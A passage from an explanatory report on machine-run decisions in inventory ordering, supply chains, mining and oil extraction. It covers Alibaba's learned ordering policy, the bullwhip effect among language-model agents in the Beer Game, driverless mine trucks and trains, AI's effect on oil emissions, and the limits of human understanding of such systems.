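For each product, the network receives the stock on hand and the quantity due to arrive on each coming day. It also receives 190 numbers describing the product and its market, including the supplier, lead time, profit margin, season, coming promotions and recent social media trends. Its output determines how many units to order. Typically, reviews take place every four or seven days and lead times are five or seven days.

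An unrestricted network can produce absurd orders, such as a large one for a product that already fills the warehouse. Alibaba therefore builds two ideas from inventory theory into the way it turns the network's output into an order. The first is the base-stock rule:

order = target − total stock, or zero if that is negative.

The second makes the target depend directly on demand. The network does not output the target itself, but five coefficients, c₁ to c₅, which give

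target = c₁ × recent sales + c₂ × longer-term sales + c₃ × near forecast + c₄ × longer forecast + c₅.

Suppose the four demand figures are 110, 100, 120 and 105 units a day, and the network outputs coefficients of 2, 1, 4, 2 and a constant of 40. The target is 220 + 100 + 480 + 210 + 40 = 1,050. With 700 units on hand and on order, the system orders 350. Except for the constant, the same coefficients would suit a product that sells a hundred times as fast, so the network can apply what it learns from one product to another. Staff can also compare the target with the forecasts, but the comparison does not show why the network produced those coefficients.

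These constraints guide the training but do not guarantee sensible orders. The coefficients can depend on current stock, so the network could in principle learn to cancel out the subtraction. The constraints still helped a lot in a test on past data. Without them, the same training method increased the share of days when products were out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and held about six more days' worth of stock. Each version had only ten training attempts, at roughly a day each, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

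Alibaba does not train the network on underage and overage costs, because it cannot observe how many sales it loses. It uses two other measures:

- **Stockout rate:** the percentage of days that end with no stock.
- **Turnover time:** average stock at the end of the day divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit waits before it sells.

Cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counts as much as cutting turnover time by about two days. For a policy with a 5% stockout rate and a 30-day turnover time, a change to 4% and 31 days is an improvement, but a change to 4% and 33 days is not. A day when one customer could not buy the item affects the stockout rate as much as a day when a thousand could not.

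The training resembles the Q-learning in the pricing experiments, except that a second network replaces the table of estimates. This second network estimates the long-run result of each possible order, and the ordering network shifts towards orders with better estimates.

### How good is Alibaba's evidence?

In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their turnover time by 9.53 days. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems. A product with far too much stock in June will often have less in July under any policy, because the surplus sells. Comparing changes in the two groups does not remove this effect, so the pilot results probably overstate the policy's effect on an ordinary product.

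The main rollout, in April 2025, covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products under the old system for a fair comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have ordered, using the delivery delays that actually occurred. Compared with the simulation, turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. The improvement was about four days for the fastest-selling domestic products and less than one day for the slowest.

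The rollout gives a better idea of the typical effect than the pilot, but the comparison is between a real outcome and a simulated one. If the simulator tends to overstate stock, the new policy will look better than it is. Alibaba could check for this by simulating the new policy too and comparing the result with what actually happened.

In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could explain the drop, and treat it mainly as a sign that the system remained stable after retraining. By October 2025, the system controlled ordering for all of the more than one million product-warehouse pairs Alibaba manages.

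Alibaba estimates that the system reduced inventory by 350 million yuan, or 7% of an assumed 5 billion. The reduction frees that money only once, but it saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. The yearly figure excludes any savings on storage and the cost of building and running the system.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, considers this the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire ordering operation, but notes that the evidence comes from the company and nobody has independently audited it. Amazon's randomised trials are better evidence that learned ordering can outperform a good formula, while Alibaba's experience shows that a company can rely on learned ordering for a whole product range.

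Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report a smaller test at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, which used a learned policy for 331 snack products in September 2025. Managers chose the products, and the researchers matched them with similar ones under the existing system. Turnover time was 5.27 days shorter with the learned policy, and the share of products in stock was 2.29% higher. Adjusting for differences between the groups a year earlier reduced these gains to 4.07 days and 0.47%, removing most of the improvement in availability but less than a quarter of the reduction in turnover time.

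### Language models and ordering

Language models can use information that is hard to put into a formula, such as that a product is swimwear and summer is ending. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some based on real sales data. The problems included sudden changes in demand and orders that never arrived. The score measures profit on a common scale. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model.

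| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| A base-stock formula | 0.445 |
| The language model | 0.494 |
| The formula, using the model's estimates of demand and lead time | 0.501 |
| The language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The models were good at detecting lost orders and real shifts in demand. They were worse at tracking deliveries on the way, and sometimes treated random variation as a trend. The formula did better when lead times were long and fixed.

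The formula was a weak baseline, however, because it averaged all past demand and could not detect a change. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports a score of 0.6311 on the same problems with a system that uses a language model only to design the ordering policy. Statistical forecasts and conventional inventory rules then place the orders. The system's design draws on the cost structure of these problems, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a retailer can benefit from a language model without using it for every order, and a fixed policy is easier to test before use.

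### What people still set

At Alibaba, staff enter targets for availability and turnover in the company's operating system, which converts them into the weights used in training. Setting these targets requires the same judgement as setting the underage and overage costs in the formula. People also choose the suppliers and negotiate delivery terms, which the network takes as given.

Some technical settings can also affect how much a system buys. Amazon's simulator has to stop at some point and assign a value to the remaining stock. Madeka and colleagues explain that if that value is zero, the network learns to buy cautiously, whereas a high value leads it to buy more. The choice made little difference in their tests, but it could matter more for a product that spoils or goes out of fashion.

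Retraining also requires choosing how much past data to use. Alibaba aims to retrain about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. This helps the policy follow changing tastes, but data from July to September may include nothing like the November sales. JD.com ran into a related problem in a simulation of a major promotion, where the policy bought too little in advance because ordinary days dominated the training data. Zhao and colleagues corrected this by training the policy further on a small set of experts' decisions, which reduced lost sales by 14%.

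Each of these settings affects a very large number of orders. If Alibaba's managers decided that one percentage point fewer stockouts was worth three extra days of stock instead of two, the next retraining could raise orders for more than a million product-warehouse pairs without anyone having to approve the increases.

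## Why do chains of ordering systems overreact?

A retailer's orders are its supplier's demand, so an ordering program that works well for one shop can cause problems for the firms that supply it. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers nappies. Parents bought them at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers varied a lot, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble varied even more. The executives called this growing variation the bullwhip effect, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*. It is expensive because the firms furthest from the customer need extra stock for the peaks, or spare capacity that stands idle between them.

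### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, the players may not talk, and only the retailer knows what customers buy. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The only change in the game comes in week five, when customers go from buying four cases a week to eight.

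Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games played by students and business executives. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases of beer a week, although customers never bought more than eight. The variance of factory orders (a measure of how widely they swing) was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders. Firms ran out of beer, then had far too much when the delayed deliveries arrived. The average team's costs were ten times those produced by a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, which used only information the players also had.

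Sterman found that players counted, on average, only 34% of the goods they had ordered but not yet received. He compares them to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

Suppose a beer wholesaler is 20 cases short and tries to close the whole gap every week, though deliveries take four weeks. In the first week it orders 20 extra cases. In the second it counts only 34% of those, or about 7, toward the gap, so it orders 13 more. By the end of the fourth week it has ordered about 48 extra cases to fill a gap of 20. The distributor receiving those orders may conclude that beer has become much more popular.

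Most players blamed outside events for the swings, though customer demand had been flat since week five. Uncertainty about customer demand does not fully explain the swings either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes, and the bullwhip effect persisted.

Those operational causes come from work that Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang published in 1997. They named four, and none requires anybody to forget what is on order:

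- Firms revise their forecasts whenever new orders come in.
- Firms order in batches. A shop that sells ten cases a week but orders 40 at a time sends its supplier one large order and then nothing for three weeks.
- Firms exaggerate their needs when they expect rationing. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a shop that wants 100 units has a reason to ask for 200.
- Price promotions lead buyers to stock up and then stop ordering for a while.

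### How a sensible formula amplifies demand

Revising forecasts is enough to make a fully automated chain overreact. Suppose a shop uses a base-stock rule and forecasts daily demand as the average of the past p days. Its stock target is L times that forecast. L is the number of days the stock has to cover, which is the lead time plus one, as Simchi-Levi explains in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. Every day the shop orders what it has just sold, plus any increase in the target or minus any decrease.

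Let L be 2 and p be 4, and suppose the shop normally sells 100 units a day but one day sells 120. The four-day average rises by 5 and the target by 10, so the shop orders 130. Four days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the shop orders only 90. Sales were 20 above normal once, while orders were 30 above normal and later 10 below. Variance depends on squared differences, so order variance is (30² + 10²)/20² = 2.5 times demand variance. In general,

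order variance / demand variance ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Chen and colleagues prove this for demand that is independent from day to day, assuming the shop can return surplus stock free of charge. The ratio can exceed the formula's value if the shop also adjusts its safety stock to recent sales.

A longer average reduces the effect. With p at 20 instead of 4, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.22. A longer lead time increases it. With L at 5 and p at 4, the ratio is about 6.6. A shop that never changed its target would order exactly what it sold and amplify nothing, but it would hold too little stock after a lasting rise in demand, so a shop that adapts to such changes has to accept some amplification.

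The next firm up the chain repeats the calculation using the orders it receives. In the example, a wholesaler with the same settings receives an order for 130 units instead of 100. Its forecast rises by 7.5 and its target by 15, so it orders 145. If the shop shared its sales figures, the wholesaler would know that customers had bought only 20 units more than usual. Its forecast would rise by 5 and its target by 10, so it would order 140.

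The difference grows along the chain. If all four firms in the Beer Game used this rule, with L at 2 and p at 4, their order variance as a multiple of customer demand variance would be at least:

| Firm | Sales data not shared | Sales data shared |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39.1 | 13 |

Without shared data, each firm multiplies the variance by 2.5. With shared data, the formula for each firm uses the sum of the L values up to that firm, so the variance grows more slowly. It still grows because every firm has to adjust its own stock when the common forecast changes.

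Serving many shops does not solve the problem either. Random differences between shops partly cancel out in the total orders a manufacturer receives, but also in total customer demand. Chen and colleagues find the same minimum ratio for many shops as for one, as long as they all use this rule with the same settings.

Learned ordering policies may have a similar weakness. Alibaba's network, for example, sets a target that depends on recent sales, and the company trains it on stockouts and turnover time. Neither measure includes the cost to a supplier of orders that swing from week to week, so the training doesn't directly reward steady orders.

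### Language models play the Beer Game

A language-model agent need not follow a fixed formula, so it could in principle avoid these swings. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of each of the four firms. In the best set-up, the agents used a small Qwen model (the paper is inconsistent about which version), were told current customer demand and had a spending limit. Their costs over a 20-week game averaged $652, about 80% less than the $3,207 average for teams of Georgia Tech students.

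That average is a weak standard because a few disastrous games raise it. The 11 student results behind it ranged from $695.50 to $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735, and Long and colleagues had left out one team that lost $208,920. The best student team did almost as well as the best agents on average. GPT-5 mini, with no spending limit or shared data, averaged $2,142, a third less than the student average, but seven of the 12 teams did better.

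The agents were also inconsistent. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same model, instructions and customer demand. The Qwen agents' costs averaged $1,585, but one run cost $2,847. The retailer ordered nearly the same amounts each time, but orders further up the chain differed widely between runs, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this variation between identical games the agent bullwhip, as distinct from the ordinary bullwhip effect, in which orders swing within one game. The agent bullwhip appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

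The mathematics resembles that of the ordinary effect, except that the disturbance starts with an agent instead of a customer. Suppose each agent's target varies at random with variance σ², and each firm multiplies the variance of incoming orders by Γ. In a simplified model, the variance of orders at firm k is then at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹).

The factor of 2 arises because a target that is accidentally too high raises one order and lowers the next. If σ² is 1 and Γ is 2.5, the minimum is 2 at the retailer and about 51 at the factory.

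Long and colleagues tried to make orders more consistent by asking the models for 10 or 100 answers per decision and using the most common one, but orders still varied widely between runs. They attribute this to the lack of a stable ordering policy. The models overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods on the way, and asking repeatedly corrected neither error. A consistent error alone would make all the runs agree, so the most common answer must have varied between runs. This can happen if several answers are almost equally common, and the chain then amplifies the differences.

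Two other remedies worked much better. One was a budget that capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped agents from placing huge orders after running out of stock. The other was further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model played groups of simulated games and became more likely to repeat decisions from the games with lower costs.

| Qwen agents, 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Most expensive of 30 runs |
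|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

A budget limit is easy to add and works with models that a firm cannot retrain. But somebody has to estimate demand to set it. A limit based on last year's sales could block the right order if demand doubles.

Training also has a practical obstacle, because independent companies may be unwilling to share the records needed to pool their experience. Training succeeded when all four firms' experience updated a single model, which each firm then used separately. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Both versions scored decisions by each firm's own later costs, so pooling the experience probably made the difference.

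### A fire and a typhoon

Two tests from November 2026 examined how agents cope with disruptions. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), Amar ran 12-period games in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. She compared three small language models with two scripted rules. The "pass-through" rule orders exactly what the firm's customer has just ordered, and the base-stock rule updates its stock target from recent demand. The table gives order variance as a multiple of customer demand variance, first without the fire and then with it.

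| Who orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 / 7.1 | 13.9 / 40.6 | 33.2 / 101.0 | 40.9 / 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 / 24.7 | 30.0 / 73.8 | 65.1 / 154.3 | 130.4 / 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 / 8.0 | 11.7 / 8.4 | 10.7 / 54.4 | 52.4 / 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 / 12.1 | 16.6 / 38.5 | 17.1 / 99.4 | 13.1 / 85.4 |

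Much of the models' amplification came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed cost per order that would justify batching.

The exact figures are unreliable because each is an average of only three games. When Amar repeated Luna's fire games with the same customer demand, the supplier's ratio in one of them went from 8 to 134. In both rounds, DeepSeek amplified demand more than the base-stock rule did at every firm. It is much less certain whether the fire made a particular model worse.

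Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested larger models on a disruption that might not happen. An importer receives goods from an overseas factory through a port and supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.

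A three-day closure would cut off 12 units, so the expected loss under the first warning is 6. The best simple policy was for the importer alone to add half the expected loss to its target, which saved about 1% of total costs. When all four firms added the full expected loss, the warning raised costs by almost 10%. The retailer and wholesaler drew down the importer's stock before the port closed, so the importer, the only firm that needed the stock, had too little.

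Language models made a similar mistake. The benchmark in the table is an importer that adds the full expected loss to its target. The second column shows the whole chain's extra orders when the update raised the risk, and the cost figures are averages over all outcomes.

| Model | Extra orders, as a multiple of the benchmark | Cost added by having a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 17 |
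| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 169 |

For comparison, the chain cost about 593 in normal weather under a base-stock rule with a fixed target. Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. On average, no model's chain benefited from the warning, even when the port closed.

Sonnet lost the most even though Opus ordered more, so the size of the reaction does not explain Sonnet's larger loss. Sonnet's agents counted at most 27% of the goods already on order, a smaller share than Sterman's players counted, while the other models counted between 47% and 90%. Sonnet also ordered extra during the closure, when nothing could arrive, and the importer fell far behind on its deliveries to the wholesaler.

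In normal weather, however, all four models placed orders that varied less than customer demand. This differs sharply from Amar's results, possibly because Joo and colleagues told their agents the exact probabilities of customer demand, or because they used larger models. The chains still cost 4% to 77% more than under the fixed-target rule, which a manager who looked only for swings in orders would have missed. The extra cost came mainly from Opus and Sonnet holding more stock.

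### From the game to real firms

These simulated chains sell one product and cannot cancel an order. A real wholesaler that receives an order five times the usual size can phone the customer to check it. Real firms also have many products and suppliers, and their factories cannot produce unlimited amounts. Some of these differences dampen swings, but others could make them worse. For example, limited factory capacity can cause shortages, which lead buyers to exaggerate their orders.

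Student teams are an imperfect stand-in for experienced managers. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly at the Beer Game with repeated practice, so comparing the software with beginners may overstate its relative performance. However, Long and colleagues cite several studies in which managers and students performed similarly, and Sterman's players included senior executives.

Language models also can't simply replace human players in such comparisons. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave older models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human results but often not how widely people's answers varied. This seriously limits their use in research on the bullwhip effect, where a few extreme orders can determine a chain's total cost.

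Procter & Gamble's experience shows that the effect occurs outside the classroom, but one company's experience cannot show how common it is. Long and colleagues cite field research by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) as evidence that the effect's presence and size vary between operating environments. That research predates language-model agents, and the experiments with those agents were all simulations, so it is unknown whether agents would make a real supply chain more or less stable than the formulas and people they replace.

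A firm can check its own records for the effect by dividing the variance of the orders it sends by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 is not necessarily a fault, since a full lorry every fortnight may be cheaper than a half-empty one every week. But its supplier bears much of the cost of those swings, and that cost may not appear in the firm's own accounts.

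## How much of extraction and delivery is run by machines?

Companies that run wells and mines for fuel and metal have to decide how to operate their equipment, how fast to extract, and whether to open or close a site. At some mines, programs now drive the trucks and trains with nobody on board. Software also helps companies plan the rate of extraction and compare sites, but managers, boards and governments still make those decisions.

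### Trucks without drivers

Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, began trials of driverless trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, a mining region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto says the trucks have since moved more than a billion tonnes of ore and waste rock. Mines can convert their fleets gradually. Rio Tinto (2018) planned to start with 15 driverless trucks at the West Angelas mine, about a quarter of the mine's fleet. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* cites an estimate that the number of driverless trucks worldwide roughly quadrupled in four years, to more than 2,000.

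A driverless truck typically finds its position by satellite and detects obstacles with radar or lasers. A central program gives it a route and assigns it to a digger. If three trucks are waiting at one digger and none at another, the program can send the next truck to the idle digger. A truck stops if something blocks its path. Rio Tinto's staff monitor the company's trucks from a control room in Perth and can step in when one stops.

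The head of Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines told the BBC that the company introduced driverless trucks mainly for safety. These trucks have no driver to injure, but they can still hit people in other vehicles. The company's motive is not evidence of how many injuries the trucks prevented. A fair test would compare injuries per hour of truck operation at similar mines with and without truck drivers.

Tonnage doesn't measure productivity either. At Roy Hill, another Australian iron ore mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). That is about 6.4 million tonnes per truck, but trucks with drivers might have moved as much. The total comes from the mine's owner and the firm that supplied the technology.

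Better operations also cannot prevent a mine from running out of ore. In its *Fourth quarter operations report* (2025), Rio Tinto credited productivity improvements with 10 million tonnes of iron ore in 2024. This did not fully make up for depletion at its older mines, and the company was moving production to a new one, Western Range. That figure covers all productivity improvements, so it doesn't show how much driverless trucks contributed.

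### Trains from mine to port

Rio Tinto's ore trains also run without drivers. Rio Tinto says the system, called AutoHaul, cost $940 million and connects 16 mines to four port terminals over more than 1,700 km of track. On the first driverless delivery, in July 2018, three locomotives pulled about 28,000 tonnes of ore for 280 km while staff monitored them from more than 1,500 km away. The network became fully operational in June 2019.

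Software on each locomotive controls the train and responds automatically to speed restrictions and alarms. Cameras on the locomotives and at public level crossings let staff in Perth see the track, but staff cannot always stop a train in time. If a loaded train is travelling at 70 km an hour and its brakes slow it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it needs about 950 metres to stop. If a car stalls on a crossing 500 metres ahead, neither an operator in Perth nor a driver on board could prevent a collision. The crossing cameras are most useful if a person or program detects the car while the train is still far enough away to stop.

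The clearest safety benefit comes from ending crew changes. An average round trip covers 800 km and takes about 40 hours, much longer than a driver's shift, so drivers used to travel by road to meet trains mid-journey. Rio Tinto estimates that AutoHaul removes almost 1.5 million km of this driving a year.

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains had safely travelled more than three million km by the official opening in 2019, according to the Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*. That is about 3,750 average round trips. If "safely" means without a serious accident, the record is encouraging, but by a standard statistical rule it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one serious accident per million km.

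### Pumps and drills

Many oil wells use closed-loop control, in which a program measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts the equipment without waiting for a person. For example, the pump on an ageing well can lift oil faster than the surrounding rock refills the well. A sensor detects the change in load when the pump no longer fills completely, and the controller slows or pauses the pump until the oil rises again. This saves power and prevents damage. An engineer sets the limits and can supervise many wells from an office.

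Companies also use AI to decide where and how to drill. Processing a 3D seismic survey, which maps underground rock with sound waves, once took a year and can now take about two weeks, according to BCG figures in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. SLB, Halliburton and Baker Hughes, which provide drilling services to oil producers, use AI to guide drilling and place wells, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026).

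It is harder to tell how much extra oil this produces. *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026) says that Devon Energy, a US producer, reported a 25% improvement in production after it adopted machine learning to monitor its rigs. Production can also improve because a company has drilled in better rock or changed its equipment, so to isolate the software's effect, one would have to compare these wells with similar ones that did not use it. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) recounts that when ExxonMobil and Microsoft announced an AI partnership in 2019, they forecast that it could add up to 50,000 barrels a day.

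### How fast to extract

A barrel sold today cannot be sold in ten years. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how competing owners of a limited resource would spread its extraction over time. An owner can extract a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the profit per barrel is likely to rise more slowly than money earns interest, owners do better to extract now. Their extra sales lower today's price and leave less for later, which raises the future price. This continues until waiting pays exactly as well as selling. The result is Hotelling's rule, that the price minus the extraction cost rises at the interest rate:

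later price − cost = (1 + r) × (price now − cost),

where r is the interest rate per period.

Suppose there are 100 units to sell over two periods, extraction costs nothing, and the price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold. If owners sell q units first, the price is 100 − q. They sell the remaining 100 − q units later, at a price of q. The rule then gives

q = (1 + r)(100 − q), so q = 100(1 + r)/(2 + r).

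| Interest rate per period | Extracted first | Left for later | First price | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A 50% rate is only about 4.1% a year if the periods are ten years apart. At 10% a year, owners would extract 72 units in the first period and leave 28.

An optimiser that plans extraction needs a discount rate to compare profit now with profit later. The software can calculate the best plan for any rate, but it cannot determine how much the future should count. If a finance department enters 10% a year because investors expect that return, it also decides how much to leave for later buyers, who have no say.

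Some systems have no explicit discount rate. A program that maximises this month's production gives no weight to later months. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, AI designed to maximise only the production rate will do exactly that, but operators can add emissions, energy use, equipment wear and safety to the objective. They would then have to decide how much production to give up for each.

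Hotelling's rule is a poor guide to oil prices from month to month. The Associated Press reported that Brent crude has moved between $72 and $114 a barrel since the war with Iran began in February 2026, and those swings have little to do with interest rates. The two-period example also assumes that owners compete. A single owner of all 100 units would extract 50 in each period at any interest rate, because selling more than 50 at once reduces revenue. Slow extraction can therefore come from market power as well as from concern for the future.

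New technology also increases the amount that companies can extract. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by roughly 30% and increase recoverable oil by 8% to 20%, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. In the two-period example, raising the stock from 100 to 120 units at an interest rate of 50% increases extraction from 60 to 68 units in the first period and from 40 to 52 in the second, which lowers prices in both.

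### Would cheaper oil raise emissions?

In a peer-reviewed study published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev estimated how this affects the climate. The Alpines left Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil and gas companies and now run a campaign on the subject. Chepeliev is an economist at Purdue University's Center for Global Trade Analysis.

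The researchers gathered estimates of how much AI helps energy companies and converted them into "productivity shocks". A 2% shock, for example, means an oil producer gets 2% more output from the same workers and equipment. They entered the shocks into a model of the world economy in which cheaper production lowers prices, buyers use more fuel and investors move their money. They adjusted the model to match the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035 and ran 64 scenarios, with AI use ranging from none to heavy.

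The results below come from *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, a summary of the study.

| Scenario | Added carbon dioxide, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| AI improves fossil fuel production only | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| AI spreads at a similar pace in fossil fuels and renewables | 0.47 to 1.8 |
| AI with a carbon price of $80 a tonne | about 0.7 |
| AI with a carbon price of $308 a tonne | about 0.1 |

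When AI spread through both the fossil fuel and renewable sectors, emissions rose by an amount equal to 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. News reports of a rise of "nearly 5 percent" give the top of that range. Improvements in renewables cancelled only about a fifth to a quarter of the extra emissions from fossil fuels, which fits the study's estimate that renewable productivity would have to rise four to five times as much as fossil fuel productivity to keep emissions level. One reason is that fossil fuels supply more than 80% of the world's primary energy, so the same percentage gain affects far more fuel. Holly Alpine also told Scotten that permits and regulation hold back wind and solar projects, and AI does little about either.

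The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The model assumes that people burn more fuel when it is cheaper, so improving fossil fuel production will almost automatically tend to raise emissions. How much they rise depends on the productivity shocks, which the Alpines based partly on gains reported by oil and gas companies, according to Grist. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such gains. The model also leaves out any breakthrough AI might bring in clean technology, such as fusion or long-duration storage. But it also excludes data centre emissions and methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who did not work on the study, called it "a credible attempt" but said that nobody yet knows the net effect for sure.

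The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade group, disputed that producing more energy conflicts with lowering emissions. It told Axios that US producers were increasing output while reducing emissions through better technology and practices. If it meant emissions from wells and equipment, its claim could be true without contradicting the study, because most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil comes from burning it.

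AI could also reduce emissions outside fuel production. A 2025 study estimated that using it in power, transport and food could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to the LSE, whose Grantham Research Institute took part. That is more than the largest increase in the Alpines' study, but subtracting one estimate from the other would be misleading because the 2025 estimate assumes that people will use AI to speed up low-carbon technology, which they may not do.

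### Ministers and boards

In much of the oil industry, the OPEC+ ceilings described earlier limit how far better equipment can raise output. A country at its ceiling can use better pump control to produce the same amount of oil more cheaply, perhaps from fewer wells, but it cannot produce more without breaking the agreement or negotiating a higher ceiling.

Ministers do not fully control output either. In November most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets because of the war, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). A higher target or a more efficient well does little for a country that cannot ship its oil.

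A private mining company's board usually decides whether to open a site, subject to government permits, and may rely on software to compare plans. Suppose a section of ore would bring in $5 million after processing, but removing the rock above it costs $4 million. A planning program would include it in the mine. If the company's forecast of the metal price fell by 30% and income fell in proportion, the same ore would bring in only $3.5 million and the program would leave it in the ground. The people who choose the price forecast therefore largely determine the boundary that the program draws.

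Day-to-day operations can also change the rate of extraction. Rio Tinto produced 58.7 million tonnes of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in 2024. This was 7% more than in 2023 and above the range it had forecast to investors. The company attributed the increase to its programme for improving operations. Managers could have slowed the mines to stay within the forecast, but a company has little reason to do so if it can sell the extra ore.

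## Can people still understand how these systems reach their decisions?

An engineer may be able to explain why a planning program left a section of ore in the ground, yet be unable to plan the mine without the program. Understanding an automated system involves at least four abilities, and people can have one without the others:

- explaining a single decision, such as why a shop received 400 bags of flour
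- predicting what the system will do in new conditions
- finding the cause of a failure
- doing the job by hand if the system stops

### Why the systems are hard to understand

There are five main sources of difficulty, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source of difficulty | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | A supermarket chain with ten million stock positions | Random samples, plus a check of the largest orders |
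| Learned policies | Alibaba's ordering network | Tests with altered inputs, and limits on the network's output |
| Interaction between firms' systems | Pricing algorithms at neighbouring filling stations | Data from all the firms, and simulations of them together |
| Speed | Trading algorithms in futures markets | Limits set in advance, and precisely timed records |
| Trade secrecy | Kalibrate's pricing software | Confidential access for courts and regulators |

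A large volume of orders is hard to review even when every rule is simple. If a reviewer checks 300 random orders out of a million and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, or nearly 10,000 bad orders. One of those could be enormous, so the largest orders need a separate check.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a study of people who supervise automated plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

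Publishing a program's code would end the secrecy but would not explain how the program interacts with others. Suppose one filling station's program always charges 1% less than the station across the road, whose program always charges 3% more than the first. Each rule fits on one line, and neither contains an instruction to keep raising prices. But each full round of changes multiplies prices by 0.99 × 1.03, or about 1.02, so they double after 36 rounds. A reader would need both programs to predict this, and predicting the effect of learned policies at a dozen stations would require a simulation.

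Publishing the code could also help keep prices high by showing sellers that a rival's program will match every price cut. Giving it to a regulator in confidence avoids that problem.

### Explaining one decision

Some automated decisions can be fully explained. For example, an exchange can show a power station owner whose order was rejected that no single price would have cleared the market with that order included. Designers cannot offer such a proof for a learned inventory-ordering policy, but they can make its output easier to judge.

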